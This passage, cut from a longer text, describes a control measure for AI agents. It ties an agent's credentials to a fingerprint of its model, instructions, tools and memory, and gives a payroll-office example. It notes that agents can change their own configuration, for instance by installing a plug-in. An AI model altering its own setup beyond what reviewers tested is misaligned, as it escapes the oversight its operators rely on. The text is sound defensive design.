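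Agents can cause some of these changes themselves, for instance by installing a plug-in. Surapani and colleagues suggest tying an agent's credentials to a fingerprint of its configuration, made from the model's name, standing instructions, tools and memory. Any change to these would cancel the credentials until someone authorises the agent again. The payroll office would have to leave notes that change in normal use out of the fingerprint, or it would differ every month. The office could then compute the fingerprint before each monthly job and stop the job if the result doesn't match the version that the reviewer tested.
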